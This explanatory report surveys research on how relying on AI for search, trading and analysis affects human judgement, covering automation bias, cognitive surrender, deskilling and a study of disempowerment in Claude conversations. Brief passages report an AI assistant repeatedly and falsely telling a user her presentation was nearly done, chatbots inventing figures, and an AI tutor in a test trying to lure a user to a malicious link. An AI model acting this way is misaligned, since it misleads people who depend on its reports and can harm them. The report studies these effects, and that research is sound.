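# How reliance on AI for searching, trading and analysis can reduce human agency

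## What it means to lose agency to a search, trading or analysis tool

Human agency is the ability to form accurate beliefs, to judge by one's own values and to act on those judgements. People now give AI tools part of the work involved in each. Scientists use them to find papers, investors let them pick and place trades, and companies use them to write the analyses that managers base decisions on. The tools often do this work faster than a person could, and sometimes better. They can also leave people with beliefs they cannot check, or without the skill to carry on when the tool fails. A scientific field, a market or an institution may likewise lose collective control, which is its ability to notice where it is heading and change course.

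A biologist might ask an AI search tool whether a drug slows a disease and get a one-page answer that cites a dozen papers. The biologist still decides what to ask, which of the papers to open and what to conclude. But the tool's ranking has already determined which dozen papers, out of perhaps several hundred, the biologist will see, and the page doesn't show what was left out.

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real American medical student, called Sal in the paper, who asked a chatbot for investing advice. The chatbot invented a key figure, and Sal noticed only after a long exchange. He remained free to choose whether to invest, in what and how much, but until he caught the error he was weighing that choice using a false number.

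*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a data analysis experiment in which 20 professionals had an AI tool and half an hour to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The data did not include who had left, as noted in the brief, so participants had to create a substitute measure. When the researchers gave the tool only the brief, it built this measure from the same variables it then used as predictors. Its model scored about 90% accuracy or more but provided no information about who leaves. Eleven of the 20 submitted notebooks contained this kind of error. Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to submit an invalid result. All participants were free to question the accuracy figure and decide what to submit.

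So all three people still make the final decision. Some organisations require this through a "human in the loop", a person who must review or approve what a system does. But *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on how people work with language models, argues that someone can have the final choice over an AI's output and still lack control over what that output does. Sal could reject the chatbot's advice, but only with a reason that came from somewhere else.

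### Delegation, dependence and lost skill

A language model is an AI system that learns from text to answer questions, summarise and write. The chatbots ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a code editor or a brokerage account, so that it can carry out a sequence of actions itself.

Delegation means handing a task or decision to a search, trading or analysis tool while keeping the power to take it back. Dependence means that a person or organisation is still formally free to take the task back but cannot do it acceptably without the tool. It can result from deskilling, in which an ability declines because the tool now does the work, or from never-skilling, in which people don't acquire the ability because they had the tool from the start. An analyst with ten years of modelling experience can deskill. A graduate who has worked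 with an AI agent since their first week has fewer skills to lose, and may have no way of knowing which ones they lack.

The terms overreliance and automation bias describe single decisions. Overreliance is accepting a tool's wrong output when one's own judgement would have been right. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own. A person can overrely on a tool once without depending on it, and someone who depends on a tool for years does not overrely on it if its answers are always right.

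### When reliance disempowers a person

None of these terms settles when reliance costs a person something that matters. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer a definition meant for measurement. The authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and at two research groups outside it. On their account, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that

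1. their beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
2. their value judgements are inauthentic, meaning untrue to the values they hold, or
3. their actions are misaligned with those values.

In the paper, "values" means lasting principles, as opposed to passing preferences. Its example is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might give the resident the false belief that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure the resident, without their noticing, into ranking economic need above a forest they care about. Or the resident, short of time, might have the assistant draft a public comment that misstates their position. Likewise, an investor might rely on an invented figure, pick up a taste for risk from a chatbot, or use an AI agent that buys shares in a company the investor would have refused on principle.

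Disempowerment in this sense is an outcome, whereas agency is an ability, so a person can be disempowered without losing agency. The resident who sends the bad comment is still able to write a good one. An ability may also fade for years before its absence does any harm.

This is why Sharma and colleagues do not count every lost skill as a loss of power. They argue that deskilling disempowers people only when the lost skill was integral to perceiving the world accurately, sensing what matters to them or acting on it. In their example, someone who has given up navigating by the stars for GPS has lost a skill but still knows where they are and can go where they want. By the same test, a researcher who forgets the syntax of a literature database may have lost nothing important, but one who can no longer tell a sound clinical trial from a weak one has lost a great deal.

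GPS is an easier case than most, though, because it is reliable and drivers soon notice a large error when the road doesn't match the map. The attrition notebook looked finished and gave no such sign. When a tool's errors are hard to notice, a person often needs the skill it replaced to catch them, and in those cases deskilling does meet the condition that Sharma and colleagues set.

The definition also needs a point of comparison, because everyone holds some false beliefs before they open a chatbot. Under it, an interaction is disempowering to the extent that it moves a person along one of the three axes. An investor who replaces a tipster's column with a chatbot that is wrong less often has moved in the right direction, even if some of the chatbot's figures are wrong. Useful delegation and loss of agency can look the same from outside, because the difference depends on what the person would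 otherwise have believed and done.

### How often chats carry the risk

Sharma and colleagues applied their definition to 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values or what they did afterwards, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. A small language model first screened out conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each of the three kinds of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely, including the user's vulnerability and their reliance on the assistant. The researchers saw summaries of clusters of conversations, not individual chats.

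Over 95% of the ratings were within one level of the human label. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation that people had not labelled severe.

Severe potential was rare. In its own summary of the study, Anthropic reports rates of about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for distorted beliefs alone would still produce about 76,000 severe cases daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% in software development and about 1.2% in business and finance, the category closest to investing and analysis.

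In the typical flagged conversation, the user asked for a verdict or a script and the assistant supplied it. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to reduce the user's agency received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval fell below average when the transcript contained signs, often expressions of regret, that the user had made a judgement or taken an action at odds with their values. Users who had adopted a false belief still approved, so user satisfaction is weak evidence that a tool has informed people well.

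The study has important limits as evidence about search, trading and analysis. It covers one company's consumer product, and most of the conversations ran on models that Anthropic has since replaced. It examines each conversation separately, so it cannot show a person's skill declining over a year. It also contains little on professional work, partly by design. The first screen removed purely technical conversations, and the rating scale for actions places help with technical tasks under "none". A chat that produced something like the leaky attrition model might never have reached the second rater. The choice of questions may be another limit, since Anthropic has acknowledged, in describing a programme for outside researchers, that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the company's own questions.

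### People who feel more capable

Many regular users would not describe their experience as a loss of agency. In a Google-funded study, Beacock and colleagues followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants kept video diaries, and the researchers interviewed each of them at home or at work for about two hours. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency. They said they finished tasks faster, thought more clearly, handled their emotions and relationships better and, in fewer cases, found their way through large institutions. Several pointed to concrete results, such as higher pay or music they could not have made before.

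That feeling mattered more than errors when people decided whether to keep using the tools. One business owner asked a chatbot to build an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her the presentation was nearly done, but ten hours before the meeting she had nothing. She wrote it herself and kept using the chatbot. Sal laughed off the invented figure, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

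These findings count against the view that users are dupes. People take up AI where they feel it adds to what they can do, and some of them are surely right. But the study records the perceptions of a small group chosen for their heavy use of AI, at a time when few people had AI agents. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory, or may weaken people's abilities later. Some participants worried about this too. Travis, who used AI to extend his data analysis, described making himself do a simple sum in his head for fear of "getting dumb". Participants also felt more capable as individuals, but rarely felt any more able to influence the labour market, government or AI itself.

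### How many people use AI at work

Heavy users remain a minority of the workforce. In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's running survey, *Artificial Intelligence*. Daily use was higher in technology (44%), finance (29%) and professional services (24%), where much trading and analysis takes place. Using a different question, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) found a similar level of use in *AI and Time at Work*, with 45% of US workers using AI for work at least monthly. Only 9% said that it saved them eight or more hours a week, but this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. If dependence on AI rises with the hours it saves, it will appear first in a small part of the workforce.

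In *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, Kemp reported for Gallup in the second quarter of 2026 that people who use AI at work use it most often for writing, research and problem-solving. In November, Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) added that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing than before they had AI, though most say their work is as mentally demanding as before. This is some evidence that they haven't stopped thinking, although Ma and colleagues found that what people said about delegating often differed from what they did. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in a May 2026 poll that 39% of US adults who use language models felt they were becoming overly dependent on them for answers, even though most also reported benefits.

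### Two routes to losing agency

A person can lose agency by accepting a tool's output without checking it, checking less the next time because nothing went wrong, and getting less practice at the task, until they can no longer tell a good output from a bad one. There is decent evidence for the first steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by an international group of experts, notes that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. It also describes how subtle errors, and answers that flatter a user's existing views, can impair informed decisions. Evidence for the later steps is thinner, though doctors in one study found fewer growths in unaided colonoscopies after they had become used to AI assistance. Researchers have few long-term studies and no agreed definition of autonomy to measure against.

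People can also lose agency as a group, partly because individual losses add up. If enough people lose the skill to judge AI output, institutions lose the staff who could oversee it. Some researchers go further and argue that AI could lead to "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose control of the economy and culture as AI takes over their roles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such society-wide effects highly speculative and says no methods yet exist to measure them.

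A group can also lose control even when every member does well. A thousand biologists who use the same search tool may each be better informed than before, yet their field may end up reading the same few papers and neglecting the rest. If many investors' AI agents misread the same news in the same way, their errors are correlated, so they move prices instead of cancelling out as independent errors tend to. A test of one person in one situation, such as Sharma and colleagues', would miss much of this, because it appears in what a whole field cites and how a whole market trades.

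## Why people accept an AI's answer over their own judgement

Each time people get an answer from an AI tool, they decide whether to check it, often in a few seconds. For example, an analyst might ask a chatbot whether a company's debts have grown faster than its sales, and get a figure with a short explanation. She can work out the figure herself from the company's accounts, or just read the answer and judge whether it seems reasonable. Then she accepts, edits or rejects it.

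People have to decide whether to check an AI's answer before they know if it is right, so they go by things such as how well the tool has done before, how sure the answer sounds and how long a check would take. Researchers have studied these influences mostly in experiments where they know the right answer and can compare people who have an AI's help with people who don't.

### What draws people towards the AI's answer

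Researchers first described automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, in aviation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error it can cause. If a chatbot gives an analyst the wrong figure for a company's debt and she uses it, she makes an error of commission. If it leaves out a lawsuit against the company and she never looks for one, she makes an error of omission. Omissions are harder to study because the person has no suggestion to accept or reject, and most of the experiments described here concern wrong suggestions.

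Experts also accept wrong answers from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

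Anchoring is the pull of a number or opinion that a person has already seen. Researchers measure it by the weight a person gives to advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist might estimate that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, see an AI's estimate of 60% and settle on 50%. The pathologist has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, so the weight given to its advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. If the advice is independent of the person's own estimate, a weight of about 0.5 is generally reasonable, but people typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3.

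Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts make such estimates for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's help. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. That weight was close to reasonable, so anchoring on the AI was not clearly a mistake on average, and the experts' performance improved overall. But in about 7% of cases, an expert abandoned a correct assessment after seeing inaccurate advice. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

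People may also take fluent writing as a sign of accuracy. A colleague who is unsure will often hesitate, but a language model can state a falsehood as smoothly as a fact. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that altering how uncertain an AI's explanation sounded changed readers' confidence in the answer. Other evidence is less clear. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several styles of explanation and found no evidence that style substantially affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, fluency could plausibly worsen automation bias in medicine, but none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly.

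Checking an AI's answer also takes effort. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people with more favourable attitudes towards AI corrected fewer errors. Some of these participants may have noticed an error and left it, which is a different failing from believing it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that clinicians are more likely to defer to an AI's output when it is harder to confirm independently.

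### How researchers measure overreliance

The share of an AI's answers that a person accepts is, by itself, little evidence of whether they rely on it too much. Someone who accepts 90% of the answers may be using the AI well if 90% of them are right. Researchers therefore compare how often people accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones. They also need to know how people would have done alone, since accepting a wrong answer isn't always overreliance. To find out, they either ask people to answer first without the AI or randomly assign some people to work without it.

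A hypothetical example shows why both comparisons matter. Suppose the analyst faces 100 questions and the AI answers 80 of them correctly. Working alone, she would get half right, both among the questions the AI gets right and among those it gets wrong. She accepts 90% of the AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. When she rejects an answer, she works the question out herself and is right half the time.

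| | Questions | Right alone | AI answers accepted | Right with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 80 | 40 | 72 | 76 |
| AI is wrong | 20 | 10 | 12 | 4 |
| All questions | 100 | 50 | 84 | 80 |

Her accuracy rises from 50% to 80% overall, but falls from 50% to 20% on the questions the AI gets wrong. She accepts 12 wrong answers, and six of these are cases of overreliance because she would have got those questions right alone.

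Her overall score is also the same as the AI's would have been without her, because she corrects four of its errors but replaces four of its right answers with wrong ones. If she accepted only 20% of its wrong answers, their combined score would be 84%.

She still gains a lot by using the AI. It raises her accuracy by 45 percentage points where it is right and lowers it by 30 where it is wrong. If she kept accepting answers at the same rates, she would be more accurate overall with any AI that was right more than 40% of the time.

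### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, as if it were one's own. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps reasoning about it. An analyst is offloading if she has a chatbot add up a company's debts and then considers whether the total makes sense. If she copies the chatbot's assessment of the company into her report without thinking about it, she has surrendered. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave treat AI as a System 3, outside the brain, that can support the other two or replace them.

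They ran three experiments with puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has an intuitive wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult or ignore a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the intuitive wrong one, with a short justification.

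In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a university laboratory, some with access to a chatbot. People without access solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people without access, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

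The 79.8% figure overstates how much judgement people gave up. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and participants without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Many of those who accepted its wrong answers would therefore have made the same mistakes alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of overreliance, because Shaw and Nave assigned people to the two groups at random. On average, people whose chatbot gave wrong answers solved nearly a third fewer puzzles than people without a chatbot.

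By the same comparison, a correct answer from the chatbot added about 25 points and a wrong one took away about 14. If people treated every chatbot as they treated this one, a chatbot would need to be right on only about 36% of the puzzles to leave them better off on average.

The second experiment added a 30-second limit for some participants. Under the limit, people solved 32.6% of the puzzles they faced without the chatbot. Those who chose to consult it at least twice solved 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. People who consulted it that often without the limit solved 80.0% and 20.4%. The limit lowered accuracy in both cases, but accuracy was still about 60 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong.

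In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among participants who got neither rewards nor feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot. Because the rewards and feedback came together, the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

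In all three experiments, Shaw and Nave counted someone as surrendering whenever they consulted the chatbot and followed a wrong answer. But they could observe only people's answers, and someone who reads the chatbot's justification carefully and finds it convincing gives the same answer as someone who doesn't read it. The experiments therefore show that people's accuracy depends heavily on the AI's accuracy, but they are weaker evidence that people stop thinking.

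### Giving up on "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to do so. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked details that online text seldom mentions, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. Participants could always leave the answer blank or write that they didn't know.

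The effect was largest in a replication with 310 people and no reward for accuracy. Participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 3%. In the other experiments, also without rewards, participants declined 17% to 36% of the questions without AI and 1% to 6% with access to it.

People answered more questions with the AI but got fewer right. Across the groups without rewards, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some participants must have given up answers that would have been right. In the only experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 among participants without rewards.

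Three of the experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. "I don't know" cost nothing, so it made sense to answer only with a better than even chance of being right. The incentives partly helped. In one experiment, people with access to the AI consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions when they had the incentives, compared with 5.3 without them, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. They also declined to answer 8% of the questions, up from 2%, but participants who had the incentives and no AI declined 41%.

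In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in many search engines. Paid participants who saw it got 14% of the questions right and declined to answer 7%. Those without it got 27% right and declined 39%. On these averages, a participant with the AI would lose about 39 cents over the six questions, and one without it about 4 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected AI to weaken the effect of incentives on how readily people declined, but found no sign of this. They conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their ability to do so, at least within a single session.

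### What deliberately wrong advice can show

Overreliance is hard to study with a reliable AI, because someone who accepts every answer may just be delegating sensibly. Marcoccia and colleagues avoided this problem by using an AI that was almost always wrong. They found that people will give up a right answer, or a justified "I don't know", for an AI's mistake.

The results cannot show how often this happens in ordinary use, because that depends on how often the AI is wrong, which the researchers fixed in advance. Several newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried were frequently right on all but the hardest of the six questions. Participants may also have brought habits from using tools that are usually right. Those habits can work well on everyday questions but fail on questions chosen to make the AI fail.

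The experiments also don't settle whether an AI that is usually right would reduce how often people say "I don't know" by as much. If it would, much of the change could be harmless, since the AI would often know what they don't. The stakes were also tiny. An analyst with a reputation to protect might check more carefully than someone who stands to lose 10 cents, though a person approving an AI agent's actions all day might check less.

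### Working with an AI's real mistakes

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used errors that an AI had made by itself. They took questions from existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, reading and deception detection, focusing on those where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident. Some participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. They adopted a suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% when it was wrong.

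Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. Yet the suggestions did not reduce accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. Participants answered 24.6% of those correctly with the suggestions and 19.3% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. On the questions the model got right, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. The comparison is imperfect, because people without the suggestions could search the web and use other AI tools. But it shows that the rate at which people adopt wrong answers is a poor measure of harm, because some people would have been wrong anyway, and some wrong suggestions were nearly right and easy to correct.

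The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by giving people something specific to look for in a long text. They did harm on some tedious questions, where people seemed to use them as a shortcut. Participants also appeared to anchor on the first of the two suggestions and discount the second, even when the second was right.

For another group, GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, people answered those where the model was unsure, and the model combined the results. This group's accuracy stayed close to that of people without assistance whether the model was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues link this to participants not seeing the model's answers directly, but their description of the interface shows that participants did see its proposed answers to the subtasks, just not its answer to the whole question. When the model was right, this group also missed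 the benefit of its help, scoring 35.8% compared with 60.9% for people who saw its suggestions.

When a model splits a question into subtasks, it can also determine what people think about. In one test conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, none of which involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

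### Reviewers who caught most of the mistakes

People sometimes do much better. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for a Los Angeles court. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, here usually over a debt. Court staff have about four minutes per case to check that the creditor has met more than a dozen legal requirements. The assistant recommends whether to treat each requirement as satisfied and quotes the relevant passages from the case files.

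The researchers trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to review cases on seven requirements, with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement. They accepted some wrong recommendations that people without the assistant would have avoided, but they caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost through overreliance. Unlike the analyst in the invented example, they were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on most requirements.

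The assistant helped most when reviewers had to search many pages for a particular fact. For example, errors about the balance of a debt fell by 62%. The quoted passages may explain this, because checking a passage is faster than finding it. But no group used a version without quotations, so the experiment does not isolate their effect.

The conditions also favoured careful review. The assistant was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, and the students had ten minutes per case. They were new to the task and used the tool in a single session, so the results cannot show whether court staff would still catch its mistakes after months of use.

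*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics, in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had directly adopted a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors noticed the chatbot's errors.

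### What people report about their own checking

Surveys can cover ordinary work more easily than experiments can, but they depend on people knowing how much they check the AI's answers. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking when they used it, while people who were more confident in themselves reported more.

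The experiments show a similar pattern in behaviour. Shaw and Nave's participants who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, and Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists with more experience or more confidence in their own estimates relied less on the AI. But the survey did not measure how carefully people thought or whether their work was right. It also cannot establish that trust in AI causes people to think less, because some may trust the AI on easy tasks that need little thought.

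Fixed-choice survey questions can miss that people have given up their judgement to an AI. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reports on software engineering students who had stopped judging for themselves what an AI was doing. This did not show in their answers to the survey's fixed-choice questions, and emerged only when they described their experience in their own words, in written answers and group discussions.

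### When it makes sense to defer

Shaw and Nave do not consider cognitive surrender irrational in every case. Shaw explained in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that what matters is calibration, which includes "knowing when AI is helping you think". It is reasonable to accept an answer unchecked when the AI is more accurate than the person on that type of question and a check would cost more than it is likely to save. The expected saving is roughly:

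chance that the answer is wrong × chance that a check finds the error × cost of the error

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chatbot gets 5% of debt figures wrong and that the analyst's check would find 80% of those errors. If an error would cost her firm $10,000, the check saves $400 on average and is worth half an hour of her time. If an error would cost $50, the check saves $2 on average, and she may as well accept the figure.

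The chance of an error is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate. A tool's average error rate can mislead, because the tool may be very accurate on large companies that many people write about and much less accurate on small ones. The analyst can learn the difference only if she finds out when the tool was wrong. Shaw and Nave's paid participants found out after every puzzle, but an analyst may wait months to learn that a forecast was wrong, or never learn why.

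Someone whose job is to review an AI's work can improve the result only where the AI is wrong. If they accept everything because the AI is usually right, the organisation is paying for a check that isn't being done. Catching the AI's remaining errors takes skill, and people get less practice as they hand over more of the work.

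## What happens to skill when the tool does the work

People build a skill by doing a task many times, putting effort into it and finding out how well they did. An analyst who builds financial models by hand will sometimes spend an hour tracing an error to a debt she entered twice. The next time, she may spot the same mistake in a minute. If an AI agent builds her models, she doesn't make or look for such mistakes, so she doesn't learn to recognize them.

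Tools also tend to take over the routine cases first. Suppose the analyst used to review 100 companies a month, 90 with straightforward accounts and ten with something odd in them. If an AI handles the 90, she loses most of her practice and keeps the hardest cases. She had also learned from the easy accounts what normal looks like, which helped her notice the odd ones. But she might use the time she saves to review 30 odd cases a month instead of ten, and become better at those. Whether her skill declines depends partly on what replaces the practice she gives up.

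### Automation in factories and cockpits

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem among industrial plant operators and pilots in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator the rest, which may be the hardest. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. A failure usually means something unusual has happened, so the operator needs more skill than normal after a long time with little practice.

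Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of automated plants had learned by running the plants by hand. The plants relied on skills that the next generation of operators would have little chance to acquire. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots were a little rusty at flying by hand and scanning the instruments, but mostly still competent. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

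Manual flying skills can suffer too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann found that pilots with less recent practice flew a manual approach less precisely in a simulator. Neither study tested the same pilots before they began using automation, so neither can show how much skill any of them had lost. If thinking skills do fade faster than physical ones, literature searching and data analysis are more vulnerable than flying, because they depend almost entirely on thinking. However, a study of 16 pilots is weak evidence for that conclusion.

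### Lost skill and skill never gained

People's performance with a tool, their performance without it and how much they are learning are different things, and one can rise while another falls. Suppose two graduates join a firm and each scores 40 out of 100 on a test of analysis without AI. A year later, the one who worked without AI scores 60. The other, who used AI, scores 85 with it and 45 without it.

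The second graduate improved from 40 to 45, so has not deskilled, but has missed out on 15 points of learning. A researcher who tested only this graduate would see a small improvement and might find nothing wrong. A study can detect deskilling only if it measures people's unaided performance before they get the tool, and never-skilling only if it includes a comparison with people who learned without the tool.

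The firm may still prefer the second graduate, who does better work as long as the AI is available and usually right. The missing 15 points matter when the AI fails, or when catching its errors requires the skill the graduate didn't acquire.

### Students who practised with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment that measured how nearly a thousand high school maths students performed with and without AI. Some practised with a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, some with a guided tutor and some without AI. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, but the researchers had instructed the tutor to give hints instead of answers.

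Students who practised with the chatbot got practice grades 48% higher than students who had no AI, and those who practised with the tutor got grades 127% higher. When the students then took an exam without AI, the chatbot group's grades were 17% lower than those of students who had never had AI, while the tutor group did about as well as that group. Despite their higher practice grades, students seem to have learned no more from the tutor than from ordinary practice.

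According to Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, an article for the news site PsyPost, students copied flawed answers from the chatbot and misjudged how much they had learned. The researchers had supplied the tutor with correct solutions, so its users avoided both ready-made answers and wrong ones. It is therefore unclear from the experiment whether the chatbot harmed learning by giving students ready-made answers or by giving them wrong ones.

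Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, avoided this issue by giving their AI, OpenAI's GPT-5, the solution to each problem in advance. They recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised trials and analysed the results of 1,058. The sessions lasted about 13 to 15 minutes.

In the first trial, people attempted 12 fraction problems, either alone or with the AI in a sidebar. Those with the AI could type "answer?" and get the solution. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. They also skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

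This trial probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with the AI could meet that standard by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only six of the 191 who had the AI, so more of the weaker participants probably remained in the AI group.

In the second trial, Liu and colleagues excluded people based on an unaided test at the start. The AI group solved 71% of the problems and the others 77%, so the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the others 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gaps were larger in a third trial, on reading comprehension. People who had used the AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the others answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

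The trials are good evidence that brief help from AI can make people perform worse on their own immediately afterwards. The evidence that it makes them give up more easily is weaker, because the second trial, the better designed of the two on fractions, did not clearly find this.

The people who worked alone may simply have learned more, since they had more practice and saw the correct solution after each mistake. It is unlikely that anyone forgot how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting fast answers also changes how long people expect a problem to take, which makes working alone feel harder than before. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so they had little reason to resist that feeling. The researchers tested them straight away, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day.

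In the second trial, 61% of the people with AI said they mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who worked alone. Both groups of AI users had similar scores at the start, but they chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the beginning.

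### Programmers who learned with an assistant

Data analysts write a lot of code, so research on programmers is more relevant to their work than research on fractions. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing software that handles several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. The researchers randomly gave half of them a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

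The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. They did not finish significantly faster on average, but all of them completed the second task in time, while four of the 26 people without the assistant did not.

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. People without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how the library goes wrong. Programmers also need to be able to find faults to check AI-written code.

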